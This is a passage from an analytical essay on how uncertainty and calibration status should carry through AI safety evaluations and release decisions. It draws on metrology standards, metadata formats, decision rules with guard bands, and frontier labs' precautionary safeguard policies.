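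Grading values on these scales takes work, and a release manager with forty checks lacks the IPCC's large teams of authors, who can spend months on a sentence. A company could still grade the two or three numbers that come closest to changing its decision.

### What AI formats offer

Three formats for describing AI systems could include a status field. SPDX and CycloneDX began as software bills of materials, which list a program's components, and both have since added fields for AI models. The third, Croissant, describes datasets for training and testing models.

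SPDX 3.0, from the Linux Foundation, has an AI profile with fields for a model's metrics, limitations and domain of use. Its `metricDecisionThreshold` field is for the cut-off used in computing a metric, such as the score above which a classifier counts a reply as harmful. A company that entered the release gate's 3% limit there would mislead readers who knew the specification. SPDX also has a general field, `validUntilTime`, for the date after which users should reassess whether to use a package. That date covers the whole package, so it can't show that only the judge's catch rate has expired.

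CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, comes closer. Its model card section has fields for each performance metric's value and confidence interval. Version 1.6 added declarations, which record a claim with its evidence and can give the evidence an expiry date. An assessor can also add a confidence score from 0 to 1 with a written rationale. A team could use these fields to record that the judge's catch rate is based on 16 outputs and needs retesting by March. But the declarations are stored separately from the model's metrics, so a program that reads only the metrics would miss them. The confidence score can also suggest more precision than the assessor has, because someone with no basis for choosing between 0.6 and 0.7 still has to enter a number.

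Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has no field for a score's error because it describes data, not results. An extension for responsible AI adds text fields for a dataset's limitations and recommended uses. Those fields could be useful for describing the labelled replies that serve as the judge's reference. Anyone who read the description would learn that the replies were all short and in English before relying on them for anything else.

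In *Uncertainty Quantification*, Reed argues for a US military standard that would require uncertainty metadata on every item of information in a digital system. In one of Reed's examples, a program matches sensor data to objects in space. Above 95% certainty, it may update the official catalogue by itself. Between 75% and 95%, it must look for supporting intelligence or ask a person. Reed distinguishes measured uncertainty from uncertainty postulated by statistical means, but the rule in the example treats them the same, so the program could update the catalogue whether a 96% came from a long test or an untested model.

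The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Error size | Evidence quality | Status | Expiry date | Intended use | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 equipment labels and records | In calibration results | Traceability | Yes | Due date or interval | Through acceptance criteria | Yes, where applicable, for laboratories that claim conformity |
| Digital calibration certificate | Yes | Traceability | No | Only if the customer agrees | No | Error size, under ISO/IEC 17025 |
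| SDMX and Eurostat codes | No | Coarse, such as U | Yes | No | No | Varies; in SDMX, a blank can count as normal |
| USGS labels | No | No | Yes | No | General caution | USGS assigns the status |
| FHIR observations | Only in an extension | No | Yes | No | No | Status only |
| NUSAP | Spread | Pedigree | No | No | No | No |
| IPCC scales | Likelihood | Confidence | No | No | No | IPCC guidance, not a data field |
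| SPDX 3.0 AI profile | As text | Limitations, as text | No | For the whole package | Domain of use | No |
| CycloneDX 1.6 | Confidence interval | Confidence score | No | For evidence | Use cases | No |
| Croissant | No | Limitations, as text | No | No | As text, in an extension | No |

CycloneDX has fields in almost every column, but all of them are optional. FHIR has only a status field, but requires it for every observation. Filling it in takes seconds because the person chooses a short code from a fixed list. An AI format could copy this by requiring one status code for each number and leaving the rest optional. It would need a code for "unknown" and a rule that programs must never read a blank as "validated".

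### The missing reference

The analogy with metrology is weakest where it relies on a shared reference. Nearly everyone accepts the same kilogram, but people disagree about what counts as a harmful reply. Suppose two reviewers read all 400 of the chatbot's replies, and one labels 10 as harmful while the other labels 16. The chatbot passes by the first reviewer's labels, with a harm rate of 2.5%, and fails by the second's, with a rate of 4%. Testing another 40,000 prompts wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the reviewers are using different definitions of harm.

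Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, see this as a problem for AI governance in general. They use "standard" to mean a document, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, in which experts agree on how to carry out a technical process. In other technical fields, they write, an evaluation checks whether a product meets an existing standard. In AI the evaluations came first, and companies and governments now talk about them as if they were standards. There is little consensus about which evaluation suits which purpose, so a company can pick the ones that favour it, often ones it designed itself.

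Their objection doesn't rule out calibration, because a reference need not be a physical unit. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022) explains that in laboratory medicine the reference can be the certified value of a reference material. When a laboratory cannot trace a result to the international system of units, ISO/IEC 17025 lets it use a specified method or a consensus standard, provided that the method is clearly described and accepted as fit for the intended use. A set of labelled replies with written instructions for the reviewers could meet the requirement for a clear description today. Acceptance is harder to achieve, and Abdu and Jacobs find it missing.

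It also matters little that "harmful" is a category and not a quantity, because the draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) has a new chapter on properties that have no order. The chapter includes entries for calibrating and tracing the examinations that assign these properties, and most of its terms come from clinical laboratories. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) reports that one of the committee's working groups concluded at a November 2025 workshop that metrologists and AI researchers need shared terms and that uncertainty is relevant to AI classification.

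So a company can say that it has compared its judge with its own reviewers' labels, but it can't yet claim a chain that ends in something outsiders accept. Most status labels are useful even so. A label can show that the team assumed a false-alarm rate of zero, or that the policy lead meant to revisit the 3% limit, without an agreed definition of harm. USGS's labels show whether staff have finished their review, and SDMX's P shows that an agency expects to revise a figure. Where no measurement standard exists, clause *7.1.5 Monitoring and Measuring Resources* of AS9100, the aerospace industry's quality standard, requires a company to record the basis it used for calibration, and the equipment's status must still be identifiable.

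Metrologists haven't settled how to define measurement uncertainty, though laboratories have continued to calibrate instruments during the debate. At a webinar in July 2025, about 450 people commented on a proposed new definition. Two thirds favoured it, but half wanted more justification, and the draft vocabulary that the committee discussed in January 2026 kept the old definition.

The label "validated" depends on a suitable reference, and Abdu and Jacobs give a reason to be wary of it. They doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, because this could give evaluations authority they haven't earned. A company could gain the same authority by testing its judge against its own staff's labels, under its own definition of harm, and labeling the result "validated". Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before evaluations, with a say for experts in the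 relevant harms and for the people affected.

That will take years for many kinds of harm, and people can use the wait as an argument for delaying regulation. Abdu and Jacobs read Dario Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee this way. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that testing is much less developed for AI than for aircraft and cars, and called for funding to improve measurement. Status labels weaken the argument for delay, because a regulator can write rules for provisional numbers, for instance by requiring a wider margin or an earlier retest.

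A company could label a number "validated" only if it also states what the number was checked against and who chose that reference. For example, the company could write "validated against 300 harmful replies, labelled by two of the developer's employees". This is long for a label, but a regulator who distrusts the developer's definition of harm could then treat the number as provisional.

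## Carrying uncertainty and status through a calculation

A label such as "validated against 300 harmful replies" describes one number, but most decisions use a result calculated from several. Metrologists long ago agreed how to calculate the uncertainty of such a result from the uncertainties of its inputs. There is no agreed method for calibration status, and the obvious rule, that a result is provisional if any of its inputs is, soon marks almost everything as provisional.

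### How errors combine

The standard method comes from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, known as the GUM, which the JCGM also publishes. If a result y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, its standard uncertainty u(y) follows from the law of propagation of uncertainty:

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The coefficient cᵢ is how much y changes when xᵢ changes by one unit (the partial derivative). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the errors in two inputs move together. The second sum covers every pair of inputs and is zero if all the errors are independent.

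*Quantifying and combining uncertainty for improving the behavior of Digital Twin Systems* (Deantoni, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) describes a small incubator whose controller averages the readings of two thermometers, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.289 °C. Each coefficient is ½, so if the errors are independent, the average has an uncertainty of ½ × √(0.289² + 0.289²), or 0.204 °C. If both thermometers came from a batch with the same fault, the correlation r between their errors would be 1, and the average would be as uncertain as either reading.

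### Correcting for an imperfect judge

At the release gate, the flagged rate q has two sources: harmful replies that the judge catches, and harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Let p be the true harm rate, Se the judge's sensitivity (its catch rate) and Sp its specificity (the share of harmless replies it leaves alone). Then

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

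Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the judge caught 13 of the 16 harmful outputs, or about 80%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The team assumed there were no false alarms, so Sp is 1. The harm rate is 0.02 / 0.8, or 2.5%. Dividing the flagged rate's sampling error of 0.7 points by 0.8 gives 0.875 points. The error in the catch rate adds only 0.31 points, because each one-point error in the catch rate changes the harm rate by about 0.03 points. The combined error is √(0.875² + 0.31²), or 0.93 points.

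If the specificity is 0.99 instead of 1, the harm rate falls from 2.5% to about 1.3%, and at 0.98 it falls to zero. A one-point error in the specificity changes the result 39 times as much as a one-point error in the catch rate. But the team entered the specificity as exactly 1, with no error, so the margin of 0.93 points doesn't include any uncertainty about it. Readers who see "2.5%, give or take 0.93 points" can't tell that the specificity, the most influential input, is a guess.

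Testing the guess would make the error bar wider, even though the team would know more than before. If the team labelled 300 harmless replies and the judge wrongly flagged 3 of them, the harm rate would be 1.3% with an error of 1.15 percentage points. A manager who ranks evaluation teams by the size of their error bars will therefore favour those that test their guesses less.

The correlation term matters when several results depend on one judge. Suppose the company tests ten chatbots with this judge, gets 8 flags in 400 from each, and averages the ten harm rates to find the typical rate. All ten results share the same error in the catch rate, which averaging does not reduce, so the average has an error of 0.42 points. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.93 / √10, or 0.29 points. The correlation between any two results is only about 0.11, but its effect adds up over 45 pairs.

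### When simulation is necessary

Two standard errors either side of 1.3% give a range of about −1.0% to 3.6%, but a harm rate can't be negative. The GUM's law replaces the formula with a straight line near the best estimate, which works well for small errors but can mislead when the errors are large, the formula curves sharply or the result is close to a hard limit such as zero.

A Monte Carlo simulation avoids the straight-line approximation. *Uncertainty-aware Design Decisions through Probabilistic Uncertainty Quantification and Consistent Merging* (Hagel, Mäkelburg and colleagues, 2026) explains how a program draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. If each input has only a few possible values, the program can go through every combination and get an exact answer. Neither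 method helps with the untested specificity, because a program that uses a value of 1 in every run misses the same uncertainty as the formula.

Simulation can also help when people know little about an input's distribution. In *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024) studied chains of tools that repair software. A classifier looks for security flaws, a second tool tries to fix those it finds, and a classifier checks the repairs. Developers rarely publish a mathematical model of their tools' errors, so Mezzi and colleagues collected 2,328 catch rates from 115 publications. The rates ranged from 0.07 to 1.00 with a mean of 0.74, and the simulation used only those three figures to set bounds.

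In their model, such a chain can overstate its success. Given 1,000 flaws, a classifier that catches 74% of them finds 740, and a fixer that repairs half of what it receives repairs 370. When the classifier checks the other 370, it again misses 26%, so about 96 unrepaired flaws pass as fixed. The chain appears to have repaired 466 of 740 flaws, or 63%, but it has repaired only 37% of the original 1,000. The model also favors the chain by assuming that the fixer never breaks working code and that repaired code is no harder to classify.

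Replacing an untested constant with a range can reveal uncertainty that the constant hid, but the range can exaggerate that uncertainty if it ignores existing measurements. In the simulation, a nominal fix rate of 50% became a range of 3% to 50%. For AIBugHunter, a real tool chain with a reported repair accuracy of 44%, the range was 3% to 47%. The 3% appears to be an extreme case rather than a plausible average, because it matches the worst catch rate in the literature (0.07 × 0.50) and another result from the same simulation implies that the chain fixes between a third and a half of the flaws. AIBugHunter's detector also has a published catch rate of 86%. If that holds in use, the chain fixes about 38% of flaws, which is below the reported 44% but far above 3%.

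### The weakest-input rule

A cautious rule is that a result's status can be no better than that of its least validated material input. An input is material if it could change the conclusion, and an expired input counts as provisional at best. The corrected harm rate uses a provisional catch rate and an assumed specificity, so its status is "assumed".

The rule sets only an upper limit on a result's status, because a team can put validated inputs into the wrong formula. A direct test of the result can override the rule. For example, if reviewers read all 400 replies themselves, the team could validate the harm rate without knowing anything about the judge.

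The main fault of the rule is that one doubtful input affects the status of every result that depends on it. Nearly every long calculation includes something untested, so before long every result is provisional or worse and people stop looking at the label. Under Eurostat's older guidance, for example, one estimate for Malta marks the total for the whole EU.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe two rules they had earlier recommended for calculating confidence in a safety argument. One multiplied together the confidence in each supporting claim, and the other added up the doubts. With twenty independent claims at 95% each, multiplication gives 36% confidence, while the doubts add up to 100%, which leaves zero confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because confidence in the main conclusion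 always came out very low and hardly depended on the argument. They point out that claims can support a conclusion in different ways. For example, two different tests for the same fault should raise confidence, not lower it.

A better version of the weakest-input rule weights each input by its influence on the result. Hagel and colleagues do this for the size of errors, using Sobol indices, which measure the share of a result's variance that comes from each input. Their example is the gap that a car's brake caliper needs to hold the disc and pad. The thickness of the friction pad accounts for 58% of the variance in the gap, the disc for 31% and the pad's backing plate for 11%. An engineer who wants a more predictable gap should therefore start with how the factory makes the pads.

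Applied without thought, however, this method would discard the most important warning at the release gate:

| Input | Value and standard error | Share of variance | Harm rate if the input varies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 2.0%, 0.7 points | 89% | 1.6% to 3.4%, for flagged rates of 1.3% to 2.7% | Validated as a count of flags |
| Catch rate | 80%, 10 points | 11% | 2.9% to 2.2%, for catch rates of 70% to 90% | Provisional |
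| Specificity | 100%, none stated | 0% | 2.5% to 0%, for specificities of 100% to 98% | Assumed |

An input entered as exact has no variance, so its share of the result's variance is zero. For an assumed input, the team should instead try the whole range of values nobody has ruled out and see whether the conclusion changes.

One calculation can produce two results with different statuses. A specificity below 100% can only lower the estimated harm rate, so testing for false alarms could strengthen the chatbot's pass but not overturn it. A catch rate below two thirds would put the estimate above the 3% limit. The pass therefore depends on the provisional catch rate and the provisional limit, and "provisional" is a fair label for it. The 2.5% estimate remains "assumed", which matters to the team that wants to use it as a normal rate for safe chatbots.

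### Data types and contracts

People forget to do these calculations by hand, and some programming systems do part of them automatically. In Deantoni and colleagues' approach, a variable holds a value and its standard deviation, and every calculation updates both. A comparison then gives a probability instead of true or false. If x is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 and y is 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the probability that x is smaller than y is about 90%. At the release gate, comparing 2.5% with the 3% limit would give a probability of about 70%, which is harder to record as simply "passed".

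*High Five* (Zad Tootaghaj, Sampson and colleagues, 2017) used a similar data type, `Uncertain<T>`, to recognise gestures people make with a phone. Each value stands for a distribution, and when the program reaches an if-statement, it draws samples from the distribution and runs a statistical test. The developer chooses in each if-statement how to balance missed gestures against false detections, so a game and a medical app can use the same trained model differently. Accounting for the error during recognition raised the share of gestures identified correctly from 62% to 71% on a set of 20 gestures.

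Data types that store an uncertainty with each number carry only the uncertainty that a programmer supplies. A program will accept a specificity of "1, plus or minus 0" and calculate with it without a warning. A useful extension would store a status with each value and give every result the lowest status among the inputs that materially affect it.

Software can also check what one component needs from another. In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) use contracts that pair assumptions about the conditions of use with guarantees about the output. They begin with a requirement for the whole system, such as a limit on the probability of a bad outcome. They then use this requirement and the behaviour of the later components to work out the conditions an earlier component's uncertainty measure must meet. They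 applied the method to a self-driving system and to one that detects aircraft or vehicles that shouldn't be on a runway. They argue that an uncertainty measure gets its meaning from how the rest of the system uses it.

The release gate shows why this is practical. With 8 flags in 400 and a limit of 3%, the company needs a judge that catches at least two thirds of the harm. Its contract with the evaluation team could therefore require a catch rate safely above 67%, tested on replies of the same kind and length as the chatbot's. This is much more useful than requiring the judge to be "calibrated". If the company then launches the chatbot in Turkish, the contract's assumptions no longer hold and the guarantee lapses. The formal method is harder to apply to language models, because Deglurkar and colleagues assume that a component always gives the same output for the same input, and many language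 models don't.

### Dependency records

A contract describes what must hold when the calculation runs. If an input later turns out to be wrong, somebody has to find every conclusion that used it. In the 1970s, AI researchers built "truth maintenance systems" for this, which stored the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when a reason failed.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents that publish software packages. Such an agent checks a package once and remembers that it passed, so it can skip the check next time. But the package may use a model that somebody signed with a security key. If the key's owner later revokes it, the package no longer passes, even though every record in the agent's memory was true when the agent wrote it. The announcement of the revocation names only the key.

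The Tether system gives each verdict one extra field, which lists the exact versions the verdict depends on. When the agent looks up a verdict, Tether follows those links through the whole memory. If anything along the chain has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and can run a new check. Tether never changes a verdict from "passed" to "failed" by itself.

In simulated histories, agents with ordinary memory published 62% of the packages whose failure lay further up the chain. Agents using Tether published 0.3% of them and made 37% fewer checks than agents that checked everything. Marking every old verdict as unsettled after any failure was about as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. Tether reopened some verdicts needlessly, including 9.6% of those about versions that still passed, because it treats any newer version as a reason to recheck.

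The method depends on complete records. When users mentioned a dependency in a different conversation from the verdict, Tether missed some links, and the share of bad packages that agents published rose to between 9% and 22%. Agents published 40 of the 81 bad packages that had a missing link, compared with 1 of the 370 that had every link present.

In a release log, links like these would let software find the products that had passed with a faulty judge. A change to the judge, its test or the 3% limit would turn every "passed" that relied on it into "unsettled". Software can do this reliably only if whoever makes the decision records the links at the time, while they still know what they used.

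### When a number changes its meaning

A number can keep its value, its error bar and its links and still mislead, because people begin to use it as evidence about something else. Xia and colleagues, in their April 2026 survey, propose writing down five things about any signal of uncertainty as a tuple, or ordered list:

u = ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩

Here s is the signal, o is what it concerns, d is its role in a decision, and r is where others can get it. The last item is a pair: a is the person or component whose doubt the signal expresses, and c is the one that acts on it.

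Xia and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether a contractor can have an exception for buying a laptop. The model has low confidence in its draft answer, and the system uses that signal to choose its next step. The system then warns the employee that the policy documents it found may not cover contractors. The signal began as doubt about the draft and has become doubt about whether anyone has enough information to decide. Xia and colleagues count three changes at this step, to the subject, the role and the place. But in their notation the signal and the pair of actors also change, so all five items are different.

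Nothing goes wrong in that example, because the warning tells the employee what the doubt is now about. At the release gate, nobody announces the changes:

| Item | Evaluation team | Release log | Another product team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 8 flags in 400 replies | "Passed" | 2.0% |
| What it concerns | These 400 replies | This chatbot | Safe chatbots in general |
| Role | Finding replies to review | Allowing a release | Setting a normal rate |
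| Where others get it | The team's report | The log | A settings file |
| Whose doubt, and who acts | The judge's; the evaluation team | The company's; the release manager | The company's; the other team |

Xia and colleagues call a change of subject "object drift" and an unexamined change of use "role mismatch". The judge may be good enough to pick out replies for a person to read, where a false alarm wastes a minute, but not good enough to decide a release. Calculating the size of the error would not reveal this difference, because the 2.0% is the same in every column.

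The survey recommends making uncertainty part of the interface contract between components, so that a program that passes on a number must also state its subject and permitted role. A signal that has lost this information, it argues, should arguably not control what a system does next. That is sensible for a release gate, which could refuse any rate whose stated purpose is review only. But this information only describes a signal and doesn't provide a way to calculate with it. The survey concludes that nobody has established general conditions under which a signal stays well calibrated as it passes through different kinds of components. It also notes the practical obstacle that a plain score is easier to pass between programs than an interval or a structured record.

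### Confidence scores as false precision

A single figure, such as "87% confidence that the chatbot is safe", may be an unreliable replacement for all of this, even if it makes forty release checks easier to compare. Safety engineers have proposed ways to calculate such figures for assurance arguments, which set out the claims and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these methods. They repeated the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. For the other three, they had no usable worked example to start from.

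In one argument, evidence showed that engineers had dealt with each of 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested engineers had not dealt with it. The score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the other hazards outweighed that one. When they then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08.

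One input to another technique was the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that input from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%, which is too high for an analyst who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete.

They object that the inventors had offered little evidence that the scores were trustworthy, and that people can trust a number more than words with equally weak support. They don't claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. They suggest three tests. Different assessors should get similar scores from the same argument, different but acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar scores, and systems with high scores should later have fewer accidents. The first test is necessary but not sufficient, because a method that always gives "medium"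 would pass it.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their newer method is not open to these counterexamples. They first check the logic of an argument, then look for reasons to doubt it, and calculate confidence only if the argument survives. A hazard with strong evidence against it would have to be dealt with before anyone calculated confidence. That order is right, and it answers the worst of the examples. It doesn't show that a score of 90% goes with fewer accidents than 70%, and they describe the figures as subjective judgements.

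They also make a reasonable case for using numbers. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and a percentage might have prevented the misunderstanding. As an example of the risk in relying on numbers, they cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

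For the release gate, the evidence supports using numbers for measured quantities, such as the catch rate, and words for status. Scoring "assumed" as 0.2 and "provisional" as 0.5 and then averaging would hide the worst input, as averaged NUSAP grades do. The four labels need testing, because two colleagues may disagree about whether a catch rate based on 16 outputs is provisional. A company can check in an afternoon by asking both to label the same twenty inputs separately.

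## Turning an uncertain number into a yes-or-no decision

Even if two colleagues agree on the status of every input, the release gate still has to either ship the chatbot or hold it. Laboratories face a similar choice when they decide whether a container is strong enough or a water sample is clean enough. Their rules work well when someone has measured the size of the error, but an untested input needs separate treatment.

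### Decision rules and guard bands

The main guide is JCGM 106, from the committee that publishes the GUM. OIML, the international body for legal metrology, reprinted it as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It distinguishes two limits that a release gate usually combines into one. The tolerance limit applies to the true value, so here it is a harm rate of 3%. The acceptance limit applies to the measured value. Under "simple acceptance" the two limits are equal, and a product that measures just inside them has nearly a 50% chance that its true value is outside the tolerance limit.

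Simple acceptance is reasonable when the measurement is precise enough. One rule for checking measuring instruments limits two standard errors to a third of the permitted error. By analogy, the limit for the release gate would be 1 percentage point, but two standard errors there equal 1.86 percentage points.

The alternative is a guard band, which sets the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that a product meets an upper limit T is

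P = Φ((T − y) / u)

where y is the estimate, u is its standard uncertainty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 95% chance, y must be at least 1.64 standard uncertainties below T, so the acceptance limit is T − 1.64u.

A guard band can also protect the person being tested. Suppose a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of its reading, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h. OIML calculates that they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

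Reducing one kind of error increases the other. In another of the guide's examples, 10 in every 100 resistors a factory makes are outside the specification. After a test with a narrow guard band, the factory ships 84 of the 100, and only one of those is bad. But 7 of the 16 it rejects are good.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, doesn't prescribe a particular guard band. According to *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) by ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditors, a laboratory that declares a pass or fail must define its decision rule, agree on it with the customer and name it in the report, unless the specification already includes one. ILAC expects the two to agree before the measurement, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

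ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With a guard band of two standard errors, the chatbot's 2.5% would be a conditional pass, because it lies between 1.1% and 3%. "Conditional pass" would be a better log entry than "passed", though somebody would still have to decide what a conditional pass permits.

One weakness of the laboratory model here is that it has the customer choose the rule and take the risk of a wrong answer. An AI company chooses its own rule, and much of the risk falls on users who never see that rule.

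### Applying the rule to the release gate

The corrected estimate of 2.5%, with an error of 0.93 points, is below the 3% limit, so the chatbot passes a simple comparison. But the chance that the true rate is within the limit is only about 70%. For that chance to be 95%, the estimate must be no higher than 3 − 1.64 × 0.93, or about 1.5%, so the gate should hold the chatbot. To pass, the chatbot could have had at most 4 of its 400 test replies flagged by the judge, and the judge flagged 8.

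A guard band allows only for the errors in u, which still leaves out the untested false-alarm rate. JCGM 106 assumes that whoever took the measurement has already corrected for every significant systematic effect they know of. The decision depends heavily on what a test for false alarms finds:

| What the team knows about false alarms | Estimated harm rate | Standard error | Upper bound (one-sided 95%) | Decision |
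|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it assumes there are none | 2.5% | 0.93 points | 4.0% | Hold |
| The rate is exactly 1% | 1.3% | 0.90 points | 2.7% | Pass |
| 3 false alarms in 300 harmless replies | 1.3% | 1.15 points | 3.2% | Hold |
| 10 false alarms in 1,000 harmless replies | 1.3% | 0.98 points | 2.9% | Pass |

If the judge's specificity is 0.99, the chatbot should pass, but a test on 300 replies is slightly too small to show that it does. The estimate falls, but the remaining uncertainty about the false-alarm rate keeps the upper bound above 3%.

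### Choosing the next test

The value of information is how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning something before deciding. If no possible result would change the decision, the information has no value for that decision.

By this measure, another test of the judge's catch rate would be a waste. Even if the judge caught every harmful reply, the estimate would be 2.0% with an error of 0.7 points, and the upper bound would be about 3.2%. More prompts wouldn't be enough either, because the catch rate would still be uncertain. If the flagged rate stayed at 2.0%, even an unlimited number of prompts would leave the bound just above 3%. Only a test for false alarms could by itself lead to the chatbot's release.

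The quickest such test is to read the 8 flagged replies, which takes minutes. If reviewers find that at least 4 are harmless, no more than 4 valid flags remain, and the chatbot meets the acceptance limit. Labelling 1,000 harmless replies takes much longer, but other teams with similar products could reuse the result.

Suppose the labelling costs $2,000, and holding a chatbot that should have passed costs $50,000. The labelling is worthwhile if it has more than a 4% chance of leading to the chatbot's release. The team needs only a reason to think the chance is above 4%, not a precise estimate.

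Better measurement can benefit the company more than its customers. In one example from OIML, a factory that uses simple acceptance cuts its measurement uncertainty to a fifth with new equipment. The share of products that are bad but accepted falls from about 0.1% to 0.04%, while the share that are good but rejected falls from about 1.5% to 0.07%.

Sometimes a team can safely ignore the uncertainty. If the judge had flagged 1 reply in 400, the upper bound on the flagged rate would be about 1.2%. Even if the judge caught only half of the harm, the harm rate would be at most about 2.4%, which is below the 3% limit, and false alarms could only lower it. If the judge had flagged 40 replies and half were mistakes, 5% of the replies would be harmful, which is above the limit. As long as the limit stays at 3%, no plausible error rate would change either decision. The team should still record what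 it assumed, because another team may use the number for a decision with less margin.

### Four responses to an untested input

When a plausible value would change the decision, the best response depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the chatbot has a 70% chance of meeting the limit, releasing it is better only if a wrong release is less than about 2.4 times as bad as wrongly holding it back. Requiring a 95% chance makes sense if a wrong release is 19 times as bad, because 95 / 5 = 19.

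| Response | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Block the release | A wrong release could do severe or permanent harm, and delay is cheap by comparison |
| Send the case to a person | The person can find out something the gate can't, for less than the expected cost of a mistake |
| Proceed with limits | Harm grows with the number of users or the model's powers, and the company can detect and reverse it |
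| Proceed and record the assumption | A mistake is cheap and easy to undo |

Blocking would suit a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be excessive for a tool that suggests titles for internal memos, where someone can replace an offensive title in seconds and apologize. Recording the assumption is enough for that tool, provided somebody reviews it before the tool goes to the public.

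Sending a case to a person helps if the person can read the 8 flagged replies. A manager who sees only "2.5%, provisional" has no more evidence than the gate used, so the review only delays the decision and adds a signature.

Limits are often the best choice for an ordinary chatbot. The company could release it to 1% of users, have staff read a sample of its replies, and expand access if the sample is clean. This also produces labelled replies from real use, which the original 400 prompts could not provide. A limited release works badly for harms that one user can cause alone or that take years to appear.

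Software can apply most of these responses automatically. The *Decision Policies Guide* for Calibrated Explanations, a library that adds uncertainty intervals to predictions, includes code that acts only when the lower end of an interval is above a threshold. Other examples defer a case when the interval contains the decision boundary, send doubtful cases to experts, or mark them and continue. The library can also stop with an error. By default, it does none of this, so a developer has to turn these responses on.

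The guide's sample policy for approving credit requires at least 1,000 calibration samples, refreshed monthly. This is a good rule about a number's status, but it appears in descriptive text. The sample decision code checks only the predictions and their intervals, so a program built from these examples would keep approving credit after its calibration had expired.

### Precautionary safeguards for frontier models

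Frontier AI companies have released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't tell whether the models needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and required stronger protections for models that reached them. The version in force in May 2025 allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary protections only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

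This requirement was a guard band without a stated width. The first version of the policy specified a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic removed that number in October 2024 because it couldn't say with confidence how large the buffer should be. Removing an unsupported number was reasonable, but without one, outsiders can't easily check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections before it had determined whether the model required them. The protections included classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Anthropic wrote in its report on the decision that it wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to have to refine them. It could remove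 or adjust them if later tests showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold for requiring them.

This decision risked less harm than the alternative. Unnecessary classifiers block some legitimate questions and use moderately more computing power, but leaving out necessary ones could help somebody build a weapon. Anthropic could also turn on the protections and go ahead with the release without waiting for its tests to give a clear answer.

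OpenAI, which has a broadly similar framework, made a comparable decision in July 2025. It applied its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

Precaution is harder when the safeguards are expensive or need other companies' cooperation. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. While the risk was uncertain, Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models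 but had only a weak case for asking others to act. It also warned that a single company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place.

The same month, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Instead of relying on that judgment alone, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk as a precaution. Publishing the report does no harm if the model turns out to be below the threshold.

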